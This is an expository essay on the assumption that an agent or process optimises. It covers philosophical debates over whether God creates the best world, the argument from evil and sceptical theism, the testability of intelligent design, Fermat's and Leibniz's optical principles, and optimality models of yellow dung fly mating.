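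In *God and the Best*, Langtry (1996) calls a world prime if God can bring it about and cannot bring about a better one. He argues that God would choose a prime world if there were any, because, other things being equal, it is morally better to bring about the better state of affairs. He then considers what might make other things unequal. A person may show admirable moderation by turning down an improvement to an already satisfactory life, but God would not be greedy in choosing a prime world. Langtry also does not think that duty or loyalty to friends would prevent God from choosing one. He is unsure only about self-sacrifice, and calls his argument good but far from decisive.

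A prime world need not be one of the best possible worlds. Langtry assumes that the best possible worlds contain creatures who are free to do wrong but never do. If God's goodness ensured that he brought about such a world whenever he could, the way creation was set up would rule out wrongdoing, so nobody in that world would be free to do wrong and it would not be one of the best. Langtry concludes that God cannot bring about any of the best possible worlds. Even somebody who could identify them should therefore not expect God to have created one.

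Adams argues that God may create a world that is not the best, even when a best world is available. He describes a world whose creatures have lives worth living, are as happy as they could have been in any world, and would not exist in the best world. God wrongs none of them by creating it, and he does not wrong the creatures of the best world, since they never exist. Adams also does not think the choice would show a defect of character, because it could come from grace, a disposition to love that does not depend on how deserving the loved one is. Rowe accepts that God may have no duty to create the best world, but thinks a perfect being would do more than its duty. If Adams is right, we can expect God to create a good world, but we can't work out which one by comparing the merits of possible creatures.

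An observer of a satisficer can exclude the options below the threshold and no others. Rowe's Thor will not create worlds 1 to 800, but infinitely many remain. If he creates world 888, we learn only that his threshold was no higher than that. The threshold is one more auxiliary assumption, and an observer who doesn't know it can exclude nothing. If some option meets the threshold, a maximiser will also avoid everything below it, so the observer can make these exclusions without knowing whether the agent maximises or satisfices.

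Knowing the order in which the agent meets its options would make the prediction more precise. If we know the flat-hunter's requirements and the order of her viewings, we can predict exactly which flat she will take. God sees all the worlds at once, so there is no such order to help us predict his choice.

### Options that cannot be ranked

Suppose an agent cares about beauty and safety but has no rate at which it would trade one for the other. Option A scores 2 for beauty and 8 for safety, B scores 8 and 2, and C scores 7 and 1. B is better than C on both measures, but A is neither better nor worse than either of them. A and B are not tied. If they were, raising B's safety from 2 to 3 would make B better than A, but the agent would still have no ranking of the two.

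If the agent must choose from all three, no option is at least as good as every other. The most we can assume is that it chooses an option with no better alternative. That excludes C and leaves A and B.

We can also infer less from the agent's choices over time. The agent might take A when offered A and B, take C when offered A and C, and still prefer B to C. Mongin showed that choices like these are inconsistent if the agent maximises a single function. But here the agent had no better option available each time it chose, so its choices do not refute the claim that it never passes up a better option.

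Koons uses incomparability to defend God's choice. He says that creating an earthworm, creating a human being and creating an archangel may all be unbeaten acts, because each creature is greater than the others in some respect. He adds that the world is not a single thing with a value of its own, so God does not maximise anything over the world as a whole. God has reason to spare each creature what is bad for it, but this does not give him a reason to minimise total suffering. In Koons's view, maximising makes sense only for an agent under constraints, and an omnipotent creator has none.

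Koons infers that creation as a whole is unbeaten from the claim that each of God's acts is unbeaten. This inference fails if goods of the same kind add up across acts. Suppose God acts twice, and each time can produce 3 units of beauty, 3 units of safety, or 1 unit of each. The mixed option is unbeaten each time, because each alternative lacks one of the two goods. But choosing it twice yields 2 units of each, while choosing beauty once and safety once yields 3 of each. Koons could deny that the goods add up, but then calling a creation "best" would mean only that no single act in it had a better alternative.

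Koons thinks the claim that God's individual acts are unbeaten is the easiest to challenge, especially where children suffer. He replies that preventing the suffering might break a law of nature, and that a regular natural order is itself valuable. This reply makes it harder to predict anything from God's goodness. If there are a hundred measures of value and no way to trade one off against another, an option can be worse than a rival on ninety-nine of them and still not be beaten by it, as long as it is better on the last.

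## Can anyone know what a perfect being would do?

Someone who cannot work out which world a perfect God would choose may still feel sure that God would never allow certain things. Philosophers who argue from evil against God's existence rely on such judgements. They only have to show that something has happened that no perfect being would have allowed, which doesn't require identifying God's best option.

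### Suffering with no visible point

William Rowe, who also argued from endless series of worlds, published the best-known argument of this kind in 1979. He describes a fawn caught in a forest fire, which lies horribly burned for several days before it dies. Call an evil pointless if God could have prevented it without losing a greater good or allowing something at least as bad. Lovering (2009), in *On what god would do*, gives Rowe's argument in this form:

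1. Probably, there are pointless evils.
2. If God exists, there are no pointless evils.
3. Therefore, probably, God does not exist.

Premise 2 applies the optimality assumption to a God who cares about his creatures. A world with a pointless evil always has a better alternative, so such a God would not choose it. Most of the dispute is about premise 1.

Rowe supports premise 1 by pointing out that nobody can think of a good that would justify the fawn's suffering. How much this shows depends on how likely we would be to notice such a good if there were one. Seeing no horse in a field is a good reason to think that the field has no horse in it, but seeing no ants from the gate is a poor reason to think that it has no ants. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether a justifying good exists, and let q be the probability that we would notice it if it did. If there is no such good, we certainly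 won't notice one. After a fruitless search, the probability that there is none is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)) = 1 / (2 − q).

If q is 0.9, this comes to about 91%. If q is 0.1, it is about 53%, hardly more than before the search.

Sceptical theists hold that human beings are not in a position to judge whether God has a justifying reason for a given evil. Stephen Wykstra, who started the modern debate about this reply in 1984, thought that q was very low. He compared us to a month-old baby, who can't be expected to see why its parents allow it to suffer some pain. In a passage that Lovering quotes, Daniel Howard-Snyder makes the weaker claim that our limitations give us good reason to doubt whether we would be highly likely to see God's reason if there were one. On this view we do not know q, so we cannot tell how much evidence our failure to find a justifying good provides.

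A sceptical theist who has other grounds for believing in God can still infer that every evil has a justifying reason, without knowing what any of the reasons are. Leibniz inferred a fact in the same way when he concluded that this world is the best.

### Ignorant about evil, confident about universes

The philosopher Graham Oppy noticed that Howard-Snyder's defence of God appeared in the same book as an argument by Robin Collins from the "fine-tuning" of physics. Collins starts by claiming that life would have been impossible if certain physical constants had been slightly different. He says that the existence of conscious, thinking creatures is a good thing, so it would be neither a surprise nor unlikely for a good God to make a world fit for them.

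Oppy grants that the goodness of conscious life would give God some reason to create it, just as the badness of horrendous suffering would give him some reason to prevent it. But other reasons might outweigh either of these, so we can't say what God would do without knowing how all his reasons balance. Oppy asks why a nonbeliever should trust our judgement of that balance when we ask what kind of universe God would create, but distrust it when we ask what evil he would prevent. He does not think Christian apologists can reasonably "have it both ways".

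Lovering generalises this complaint. A theist must say that we can know what God would do in every case, in some cases or in none, and Lovering argues that each answer has a drawback.

A theist who thinks we can know in every case what God would do can no longer say that we don't know whether God would allow the fawn's suffering. Unless she finds a new objection to premise 1, she has to show that her grounds for believing in God outweigh Rowe's evidence. Rowe admits that such grounds could justify belief. Lovering adds that few theists would want to claim so much knowledge. That would include knowing whether God would let coffee sell for a thousand dollars an ounce, or let the Boston Red Sox win baseball's World Series five years in a row.

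Lovering says that if we can never know what God would do, theists must give up every positive argument for God's existence, because each one depends on a claim about what God would do. He exempts theists who hold that belief in God needs no argument.

The remaining view, which sceptical theists usually hold, is that we know what a perfect being would do in some cases only. Lovering thinks they need a principled way to separate the cases. He suggests that we might be ignorant only when the answer depends on what is good all things considered, but Collins's argument depends on that too. If Collins meant only that conscious life is good other things being equal, its existence might still be bad on balance, and God might not create it. Whatever God does has to be compatible with his perfect goodness, so on this suggestion we could never know what God would do. Lovering also argues that if we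 know too few of the possible goods to call an evil pointless, we know too few of the possible universes to say that God would create one like ours. He allows that somebody might find a better way to separate the cases, but until then he considers the position ad hoc.

### From "allows" to "would allow"

Lovering claims that every positive argument depends on what God would do, which is surprising because many of them do not mention God's choices. He illustrates the claim with a deliberately silly argument: if some cars are green, God exists; some cars are green; therefore God exists. He reasons that since nothing can exist without God's permission, God allows some cars to be green. He regards it as a conceptual truth that if God allows something, God would allow it, so he concludes that God would allow some cars to be green. If an argument does not mention the created world, he adds the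 premise that we understand the argument and concludes that God would allow us to understand it.

He explains that "God would allow cats to exist" means that God probably allows them to exist. If the probability is 1, it is certainly above 0.5. So understood, the step is valid, but the probability in question already takes into account that cats exist. Someone who has just seen a die land on six can be certain that it landed on six without thinking that it was likely to. Write G for God's existence and X for the event. Then

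P(X | G and X) = 1, whatever the value of P(X | G).

To predict what God would do, we need P(X | G), the probability of the event given only that God exists.

If "would" expresses a prediction, then, Lovering's conceptual truth is false. If it only describes the event in hindsight, every argument for God leads to a claim about what God would do, but sceptical theists have no reason to deny that we can know such claims. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows that God exists and that the fawn suffered also knows that God "would" allow it to suffer, even if she has no idea why he allowed it or whether anyone could have expected him to.

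Some arguments for God require a prediction about what God would do. Collins's argument from fine-tuning works only if God would be reasonably likely to create a universe fit for life. The argument from a first cause, which holds that every chain of causes must begin with an uncaused cause, needs no such premise, although its defenders still have to show that the uncaused cause is God. A sceptical theist could therefore answer Oppy by giving up the argument from fine-tuning and keeping the argument from a first cause.

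*God is Not Best-Acting* (Murphy 2022) reports the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga's view that sceptical theists are in deeper trouble than this. He argues that if they can say only that the probability of God's allowing the world's evils is somewhere between 0 and 1, they should be agnostic about whether God exists. Suppose a sceptical theist's other evidence makes God's existence 90% likely, and she thinks evils like ours would have a probability of 0.5 if there were no God. If God would certainly allow such evils, then by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, his existence becomes about 95% likely. If he would certainly not allow them, the probability that he exists falls to 0. She cannot say where between 0 and 95% it lies. She could avoid the problem if her other evidence made God's existence certain, but few arguments for God claim to do that.

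### Cases we might know

Theists who claim some knowledge of what God would do can reply to Lovering that their arguments need less of it than Rowe's does. Rowe must show that probably no good justifies certain evils, including goods that nobody has thought of. A defender of fine-tuning only compares two hypotheses. If a universe fit for life had one chance in a billion of arising without God, and even one chance in a thousand that God would make it, then its existence favours God by a million to one. She can therefore be very unsure of what God would do and still have a strong argument, but she needs some lower limit on the probability to compare with one in a billion. Her opponent can also make the argument from evil comparative, by asking whether the suffering we observe is more likely with God or without him.

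Another reply is that God has told us some of what he will do. Christians who expect the dead to rise usually do so because they believe God has promised it, not because they have compared it with his other options. Erik Wielenberg and Hud Hudson have argued that sceptical theists cannot rely on such promises. If God may have a reason beyond our understanding for letting a fawn burn, he may also have one for telling us something false. Wielenberg concludes that, if sceptical theism is true, we cannot know anything for which God's word is our only evidence. Even if we were certain that God does what is best, we could still not know whether keeping his promises is best.

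Sceptical theists can answer that a perfect being does not lie, whatever good might come of it. Murphy holds that God never intends evil, and Swinburne (2022) reports in *God's Moral Goodness* that Murphy counts lying as intending evil. If God would not lie for any reason, we do not need to know what reasons there might be for lying. But many people think that a lie can be justified, for example to save a life, so a sceptical theist would have to explain how she knows that God could never be in a comparable position. Even a God who never lied might let people misunderstand him or let someone else deceive them.

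She might also point out that we trust other people without ruling out every hidden reason they could have for deceiving us. But we can check people's past statements against what turned out to be true, and we have a fair idea of what they would gain by lying.

### Whether God shares our morality

Rowe and the sceptical theists agree that God has reason to prevent suffering, but disagree about whether we could see what might outweigh that reason. Swinburne and Murphy disagree about what God's value function is.

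Swinburne argues that God's moral goodness follows from his power. He says that anyone who believes an action is morally good already has some motive for doing it, and anyone who believes it is better than another has a stronger motive to do it. Humans sometimes act against such beliefs because they have inclinations they did not choose. An omnipotent being has no such inclinations, and he knows which actions are better. He will therefore do the best action if there is one, or one of the equal best if several tie. If every action has a better alternative, he will do a good one. This would be the case if God were deciding how many stars to make and more stars were always better. Swinburne calls such a God "best-acting".

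He then estimates how likely this God would be to create a universe like ours. God could have made a universe with nothing bad in it, in which he had programmed all rational creatures to do good. Swinburne knows of no argument that this would be worse than a universe in which people choose freely between good and evil. He assumes that each bad thing in our universe is logically necessary for some good of at least comparable size, and that God has the right to allow it. On that assumption, he counts the two kinds of universe as equal best and gives our kind a probability of one half. He considers this high enough for our universe to be evidence of God.

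Swinburne gets a probability of one half by treating the two kinds of universe as equally likely, but, as with Buridan's donkey, a tie between the best options does not imply that they are equally likely. If he had divided the universes without evil into two equally good kinds, perhaps by whether their inhabitants have bodies, the same method would have given our kind a probability of one third.

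Murphy denies that there are truths about what God ought morally to do, though he accepts that if there were, God would know them and act on them. He distinguishes requiring reasons, which an agent must act on unless it has a reason not to, from justifying reasons, which make an action rational but can be freely ignored. He thinks the good of creatures gives God only justifying reasons, so God can rationally promote their good for its own sake but needs no reason for not doing so.

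Murphy supports this by looking at how philosophers have explained why human beings must care about one another's good:

- Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes appeal to our being vulnerable and dependent.
- David Hume's followers appeal to feelings that a rational being might lack.
- The followers of Immanuel Kant whom Murphy finds plausible appeal to the fact that each of us is only one person among others.
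- Aristotle's followers appeal to what makes a member of our species excellent.

None of these explanations applies to God. One could argue instead that rational creatures have a value that every rational agent must respect. Murphy thinks this is controversial in general and especially hard to believe about God, because God is the source of whatever value creatures have.

If Murphy is right, God could exist and allow pointless evils, so Rowe's second premise is false. Collins's argument also fails, because God's goodness gives us no reason to expect a universe fit for life. Swinburne objects that nobody could then use the features of our universe as evidence that God made it. Murphy replies that a view of God is not false merely because it rules out some arguments for his existence. He adds that Aquinas argued for God from very general facts, such as motion, without claiming to know what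 God was likely to want. He is less sure how to answer Climenhaga. He suggests that there is an important difference between holding, as a sceptical theist does, that God's choice has a probability we do not know and holding that it has no objective probability, but an observer could not predict the choice on either view.

Swinburne also compares God to a parent. He argues that the more an agent contributes to an effect, the greater its obligation to make sure the effect is good. Parents contribute only a small part to their children's existence and owe them a great deal, so God, who contributes everything, must owe us far more. Murphy answers that so exalted a being might be subject to a higher morality of its own rather than a more demanding version of ours. The comparison shows how large God's obligation would be if he had the kind that parents have, but whether he has that kind is the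 point in dispute.

The disagreement also matters for backward inference. Murphy imagines crossing a room to get coffee by the only route on which he steps on your toes, although other routes are just as easy. He thinks you could reasonably conclude that he meant to step on them, because he had a requiring reason to avoid your toes and ignored it. Swinburne argues similarly that God could have produced rational animals without natural selection, so it is implausible that he did not intend the suffering it involves. Murphy replies that we cannot reason this way about an agent who had no requiring reason to choose another route. He believes that God made use of the early deaths of animals without intending them. In the same way, someone who drinks a fifth cup of coffee because it is delicious, knowing that it will keep him awake, may plan to use the night for paperwork without having drunk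 the coffee to stay awake.

This makes it hard to get predictions from the one limit Murphy places on God. If God never intends evil but may foresee it and use it, we can't easily name an event he would not allow, except perhaps a lie of his own.

### A cause known only by its effects

In section XI of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume considers people who argue from the world to God and then back to the world. He has a friend, speaking for Epicurus, argue that if we know a cause only by its effects, we should credit it with no more than it needed to produce them. When one pan of a balance rises with ten ounces in it, we can conclude that the other pan holds more than ten ounces, but not that it holds more than a hundred. Nor can we reason back from such a cause to effects we have not observed. Someone who sees some justice in the world may infer that its maker is just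 to that extent, but cannot predict that the maker will correct the remaining injustices in another life. This counts against Butler, who expected a future life to complete the moral order he saw begun in this one.

Hume objects, in his own voice, that we reason in this way about people. When we see a half-finished building surrounded by bricks, mortar and tools, we infer that somebody will finish it. The friend answers that we know about human beings and their plans from countless other cases, so the building is not our only evidence. But we know God only by what he has made, and he does not belong to a species whose other members we have observed.

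### What a designer would make

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, has developed a similar objection using probability. He compares hypotheses by their likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the observations, which differs from the probability that the observations give to it. To find out whether the human eye favours design over an unguided process, we have to know how probable such an eye would be if somebody had designed it. This depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. Write O for the observation and g for a possible combination of aims and abilities. Then

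P(O | design) = Σ P(g | design) · P(O | design and g), summed over all g.

A believer in design could say that the designer wanted to make an eye exactly like ours and was able to. Sober does not accept this without evidence of the designer's aims that is independent of the eye itself.

Suppose a creature can have any one of 100 markings, and it has number 37. If chance alone decided this, the probability was 1/100. A designer who wanted number 37 and could produce it would certainly have done so, so the marking seems 100 times more probable under design than under chance. But if the creature had had number 12, we could have said that the designer wanted number 12, and design would have had the same advantage. We could say this about any marking, so the marking cannot be evidence for design.

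If we don't know which marking the designer wanted, and treat all 100 as equally likely, the formula gives number 37 a probability of 1/100 under design, the same as under chance. Suppose we then find an old drawing that gives us reason to think any designer had an even chance of wanting number 37. The probability of that marking under design is now 1/2, which is 50 times its probability under chance. If the drawing instead showed for certain that the designer wanted number 12, a creature with number 37 would refute design, provided that the designer could carry out its aim.

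Sober applies the same standard to critics of design. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that no sensible designer would have given the panda its clumsy "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone used to strip bamboo. Creationists ask how Gould knows what God would have wanted. Sober thinks this is a good reply, but it leaves the creationists without a prediction of their own. He also criticises the argument from evil, so Oppy could not accuse him of inconsistency.

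Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, defends Sober's conclusion that we cannot test intelligent design on its own. Intelligent design is the theory that an intelligent designer produced certain complex features of living things. The theory includes no description of the designer, and Lutz points out that for every designer who would probably have produced a given feature, we can just as easily think of one who probably would not have. Anyone can make the theory testable by adding a claim to it, such as the claim that cats have holes in their fur where their eyes are. Together they predict that cats have such holes, but only the added claim contributes to the prediction.

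To prevent such tricks, Lutz requires auxiliary assumptions to be "honest". Each must be supported by evidence, and anything that evidence depends on must also be listed as an assumption. Someone who infers from marking 37 that the designer wanted marking 37 must therefore list the marking itself as an assumption, so her theory gets no credit for predicting it.

### Learning a designer's aims from what it made

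Lydia McGrew replied to Sober in 2004 that we do not always need to know a designer's aims. We can look instead at how often known agents make things of a certain kind. For example, people often build machines that stop working if any part is missing. McGrew thinks we can use this frequency to estimate how probable similar systems in living things would be if somebody had designed them, even if we don't know what the designer wanted them for. Lutz objects that we have no grounds to assume that the designer makes decisions as people do, since it might be all-powerful and all-knowing.

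This objection is strongest if the designer is God. People build machines out of interdependent parts because they have to work with the materials and forces available, but an omnipotent being would not have to. Human habits would be a better guide to an unknown engineer with limited powers. McGrew would then need a reason to think the designer's powers were limited, and the theory of intelligent design does not supply one.

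Boudry and Leuridan (2011) share Sober's low opinion of the design argument but think he rejects it for the wrong reason. In *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong*, they object that his restriction on auxiliary assumptions would rule out clearly valid kinds of everyday reasoning. We often learn what a maker wanted by examining the product. The Antikythera mechanism is a set of corroded bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. One gear has 223 teeth, and eclipses recur in a cycle of 223 lunar months, which helped investigators conclude that the maker wanted to predict eclipses. Sober could answer that they already knew the maker was human and lived at a time when astronomers knew about the cycle. But they had no separate evidence of what this machine was for.

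The investigators could also check their idea against the other gears and the inscriptions. Somebody who infers an aim from the creature with marking 37 could make a similar check if the designer had independently made a second creature. If the aim has not changed, the second creature should also have marking 37. The probability of this happening by chance is only one in a hundred, so a match would now be evidence for a designer with that aim, and any other marking would count against it. Hume's friend, however, would ask why we should expect a being unlike any other we know to want the same thing twice.

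Boudry and Leuridan conclude that design is testable and fails, because it conflicts with the evidence and does not explain many facts by a few principles. Common descent explains both the panda's thumb and the useless eyes of blind cave fish as inherited parts that have changed or lost their function. A believer in design may have to give the designer a separate aim for each. Boudry and Leuridan also reject Sober's criticism of the arguments from imperfection and from evil.

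Lutz suggests that believers in design could improve their theory by stating what the designer intends and looking for evidence of it. They might ask the designer questions and see whether it answers, or search for writing on untouched stone. He adds that such writing would reveal the designer's intentions only if the designer were honest, because a trickster god would write one thing and do another.

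## When has assuming an optimum produced testable predictions?

Physicists and biologists have used the optimality assumption much as Lutz recommended to believers in design. They specified which quantity should be optimal, measured whatever else the calculation needed, and compared the result with what they observed. The inference has the same form as one about a person weighing options, although rays of light and populations of flies don't deliberate.

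### The quickest path

Light bends when it passes at a slant from air into water. René Descartes published the law of refraction in 1637. Under this law, the sine of the ray's angle in air divided by the sine of its angle in water is the same at every slant, where both angles are measured from the perpendicular to the surface.

Descartes derived the law of refraction by comparing light to a tennis ball hit through a thin cloth. Fermat thought this derivation was a fallacy, as McDonough (2009) recounts in *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics*. Ancient writers knew that light reflected by a flat mirror takes the shortest path that touches the mirror. The same principle can't explain refraction, because the shortest path from a lamp to a point under water is a straight line, and light bends when it enters water at an angle. Fermat proposed that light takes the quickest path instead,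 and assumed that it travels more slowly in water than in air.

Suppose the lamp is at height a above the water and the target at depth b, with a horizontal distance d between them. If the ray enters the water at a horizontal distance x from the lamp, its journey takes

T(x) = √(a² + x²)/v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²)/v₂,

where v₁ is the speed of light in air and v₂ its speed in water. At the quickest entry point, the derivative of T is zero:

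x/(v₁√(a² + x²)) − (d − x)/(v₂√(b² + (d − x)²)) = 0.

Here x/√(a² + x²) is the sine of the ray's angle i in air, and (d − x)/√(b² + (d − x)²) is the sine of its angle r in water. Therefore

sin i / sin r = v₁/v₂.

This ratio is the refractive index of water, about 1.33, and it doesn't depend on where the lamp and the target are. For light that enters the water at 45 degrees, sin r = 0.7071/1.33 = 0.532, so r is about 32.1 degrees. If the lamp is one metre above the surface and the target one metre below, this bent path is about 0.6% longer than the straight line between them, but light takes about 0.7% less time to travel it.

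Fermat had expected to refute Descartes's law and was astonished to derive it. An experimenter can find the index from one pair of angles and use it to predict that light arriving at 60 degrees will continue at 40.6, but a correct prediction would not favour Fermat over Descartes, since both derived the same law. But Fermat's principle, unlike the law, also requires light to travel more slowly in water than in air, whereas Descartes held that it travels faster. Nobody could settle this until the mid-nineteenth century, when the physicists Fizeau and Foucault showed that light is slower in water.

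Changing the value function from distance to time committed Fermat to a claim about the speed of light that went beyond the known facts of refraction. The experiments could have refuted that claim, so the change was testable even if he made it only because distance had failed.

### The easiest path and the least action

Leibniz, in *Optics, Catoptrics and Dioptrics from a Single Principle* (1682), proposed that light takes the easiest path. He calculated a path's difficulty by multiplying its length in each medium by that medium's resistance and adding the results. If m is the resistance of air and n that of water, minimising this sum for light passing from air into water gives sin i / sin r = n/m, where i is the angle of incidence and r the angle of refraction. Leibniz noted that measuring this ratio at one angle of incidence gives it for every other.

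Leibniz had no separate way of measuring resistance, though. The only evidence that water resists light 1.33 times as much as air was the bending that the resistance was supposed to explain. This helped him reconcile the two camps because, as McDonough points out, he could agree with Descartes that light is faster in water and still say that it takes the easiest path. But it also meant that his principle, unlike Fermat's, made no prediction about speed.

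Leibniz thought the principle showed purpose in nature. He wrote that the Creator made light so that its nature leads it to its destination by the easiest path, without the ray having to work out that path. He said that Descartes's followers were badly wrong to banish purposes, or final causes, from physics, since these also help people make discoveries. He suspected that the Dutch mathematician Snell, who knew the law of refraction before Descartes published it, had found it by a similar method.

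In 1744, the French mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed a different quantity. He believed that light is faster in water, so he could not accept that it takes the quickest path. He said that nature economises on action, which he defined for light as distance multiplied by speed. The quantity to minimise is then

v₁√(a² + x²) + v₂√(b² + (d − x)²),

and setting its derivative to zero gives sin i / sin r = v₂/v₁. If light is 1.33 times faster in water, this again yields the observed angles.

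Fermat and Maupertuis explained the same bending of light by assuming different aims and different beliefs about its speed. Nobody could have told from the angles alone which was right. Once the speeds were known, Maupertuis's formula implied that light entering water should bend in the opposite direction to the one observed.

Maupertuis extended his principle to moving bodies and used it to argue for God's existence. According to Panza's *De la nature épargnante aux forces généreuses*, Maupertuis thought of action as a real quantity that God minimises in every natural process. Physicists kept the mathematics in an improved form. Van den Abbeel's *The Tension Between the Mathematical and Metaphysical Strands of Maupertuis' Principle* mentions a textbook in which Lev Landau sets out to derive all of classical mechanics from a modern principle of least action and Galileo's principle of relativity,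 a derivation that needs no premise about what God wants.

### A mirror that makes light take the longest path

Inside a mirror bent into a hoop with a radius of one metre, a lamp stands half a metre to the left of the centre and an observer's eye is half a metre to the right. Light from the lamp that strikes the top of the hoop leaves at the angle at which it arrived, so by symmetry it reaches the eye. Its path is 2√(1² + 0.5²) = 2.236 metres long. A path via a point ten degrees to either side would be about five millimetres shorter, and one via the far left or right of the hoop would be only two metres long. Light reflected at the top therefore takes the longest, and so the slowest, path with one reflection in the plane of the hoop.

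Strictly, the travel time along the actual path is stationary, meaning that a tiny change in the path makes almost no difference to it. The derivative is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum. The wave theory of light explains why the time must be stationary. Waves that travel by neighbouring paths reinforce one another if they arrive in step, which they do when the paths take nearly the same time, whether that time is the shortest or the longest.

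Fermat knew about such mirrors. He replied that we should replace the curved mirror with the flat one that touches it at the point of reflection, since the actual path is the shortest for the flat mirror. Descartes's followers thought this was an ad hoc repair. Leibniz adopted Fermat's reply in 1682 but gave a better answer in the *Tentamen Anagogicum*, an essay of about 1696 that McDonough analyses, where he said that light takes the most determined path, meaning the one unique in its ease. In the hoop, the paths on either side of the top come in pairs of equal length, and the path via the top is the only one without a match.

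This covers the longest path as well as the shortest, but it weakens the case for a divine purpose. We can imagine a wise creator wanting to save time. It is much harder to say why he would want a path that is sometimes the quickest and sometimes the slowest. The path isn't always unique either. If the mirror is an ellipse with the lamp and the eye at its two foci, every reflected path has the same length, and light takes all of them.

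McDonough thinks that philosophers have dismissed Leibniz's view too quickly. If we move the lamp or reshape the mirror, the light still reaches its endpoint by a path of the same kind, much as a bear finds a way round a barrier to reach some honey. Leibniz could say that this path contributes to the perfection of the world without claiming that it is good for the light. Perhaps it contributes because one simple law covers every mirror, and Leibniz did count simplicity of laws among God's reasons. But then the law's simplicity would be the evidence for God's purpose, and a simple law that made light take a slower path would be equally good evidence.

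### The parts of an optimality model

Biologists assume optimality to predict what natural selection will have produced. Their models have three parts. The strategies are the forms a trait could take, and together they make up the option set. The currency is the quantity the best strategy maximises, such as energy gained per hour, and it is a proxy for the number of surviving offspring. The constraints are the facts that limit the strategies and determine how much of the currency each one yields.

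*Optimality Explanations* gives a simple example. If two foods are equally easy to find and take the same time to eat, animals should take the one with more energy. Analysing the model shows only which strategy is fittest. To predict what animals do, the biologist must also assume that evolution has brought the population to that strategy and keeps it there. This assumption corresponds to the premise that a person chooses the best option, but it needs a different justification because evolution does not deliberate.

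### How long a dung fly should mate

In the 1960s, the English biologist Geoff Parker began to study the yellow dung fly, which lays its eggs in fresh cattle dung. Males wait around the dung and seize females as they arrive. After mating, the male guards the female while she lays. Most females already carry sperm from earlier matings, which the new male's sperm gradually displaces. Mating for longer therefore lets him fertilise more of her eggs, but leaves him less time to find another female.

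Parker had to find out how a male's share of the eggs grows with mating time. Parker (2021) recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications* that no genetic markers were available, so he irradiated some males with cobalt-60. Their sperm could still fertilise eggs, but those eggs did not hatch, so the proportion that failed to hatch gave the irradiated male's share. On average, the last male to mate fertilised over 80% of the eggs still to be laid. Parker also interrupted matings at different times and found that each extra minute added less to a male's share than the one before. He used field observations to estimate how long males spend searching and guarding, and calculated that a male fertilises an average of 0.23 eggs per minute of reproductive activity.

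We can write the model as follows. Let g(t) be the share of eggs a male fertilises by mating for t minutes, and let S be the time he spends finding and guarding each female. If the currency is eggs fertilised per minute, he should maximise

g(t)/(S + t),

and the best t satisfies

g′(t) = g(t)/(S + t).

He should stop when one more minute with this female adds no more than his average gain per minute over the whole cycle. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem.

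*Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reports that the theorem predicted a mating time of 42 minutes, and that the observed average was about 36. An earlier, more complicated model, in which a male's best mating time depended on what other males did, predicted a range that included the observed time.

The predicted mating time of 42 minutes is longer than the observed 36, but a rough calculation suggests that the difference has little effect on the male's rate of gain. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, describe the male's share as 1 − e^(−ct), where c is the rate at which his sperm displaces the rest and ct is about 2.2. For a mating of 36 minutes, c is then about 0.061 per minute. If searching and guarding take 150 minutes, the best mating time is about 42 minutes. A male who stopped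 after 36 minutes would lose only about 0.6% of his gain per minute, while one who stopped after 20 would lose about 14%. The model therefore gives strong reasons to expect that matings will not be very short, but selection would only weakly favour the last six minutes.

If searching and guarding took 95 minutes instead of 150, the same calculation would give a best mating time of 36 minutes, so changing this one estimate would have removed the discrepancy. The prediction tests the assumption of an optimum only because Parker estimated the time from field data rather than choosing it to match the observed mating time.

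Later researchers asked how mating time should vary with the male's size. Larger males transfer sperm faster and find females sooner, so the model predicted that they should mate for less time, and they do. But it also predicted much longer matings for very small males than observers recorded. The model assumed that incoming sperm pushes older sperm directly out of the female's storage organs. Separate evidence from tissue sections and isotope-labelled sperm showed that the sperm first enters a different chamber and that the female's movements then carry it into storage. A simulation based on this mechanism came close to the observed mating times for males of every size. It also correctly predicted how much longer males mate with larger females.

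A different currency can lead to a different prediction. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* (1994) assumes that males maximise their reproductive success per day and takes account of how much sperm they have left. Its model predicts that larger males mate for longer, the opposite of what Simmons and colleagues report. The model changes the constraints as well as the currency, so we can't tell which of them caused the wrong prediction.

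### Replacing a story that fails

In a 1979 paper, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of behaving like Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's caricature of a follower of Leibniz, who thinks that everything is for the best. They said that when one adaptive explanation of a trait fails, biologists look for another and never ask whether the trait is an adaptation at all. For example, scientists once explained the shape of Inuit faces as protection against the cold, and later as a way to withstand heavy chewing. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer explanation might be right, but they objected to a procedure that would always produce another one. A trait may also be a by-product, like the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that inevitably appear where a dome rests on arches. The spandrels hold mosaics so well that a visitor might think the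 architect built the arches to make room for them.

Parker and John Maynard Smith, who had helped bring game theory into biology, replied in 1990. They argued that a biologist who builds an optimality model assumes, rather than tests, that natural selection produces the best solution. She tests whether she has understood the currency and the constraints, and if the prediction fails, she learns that she has misunderstood one of them. Popper had likewise told social scientists to blame their models when predictions failed.

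This answers the charge that the models are untestable, but on this view they never test optimality itself. Gould and Lewontin could still ask what would ever lead a biologist to give it up. The revised dung-fly model provides a partial answer. Researchers replaced a failed explanation, but they had independent evidence for the new mechanism, and the new model made further predictions about females that could have been wrong. If the tissue and isotope evidence had supported the old mechanism, the model would still have failed for small males, and some biologists might have begun to suspect that small males do not mate for the best length of time.

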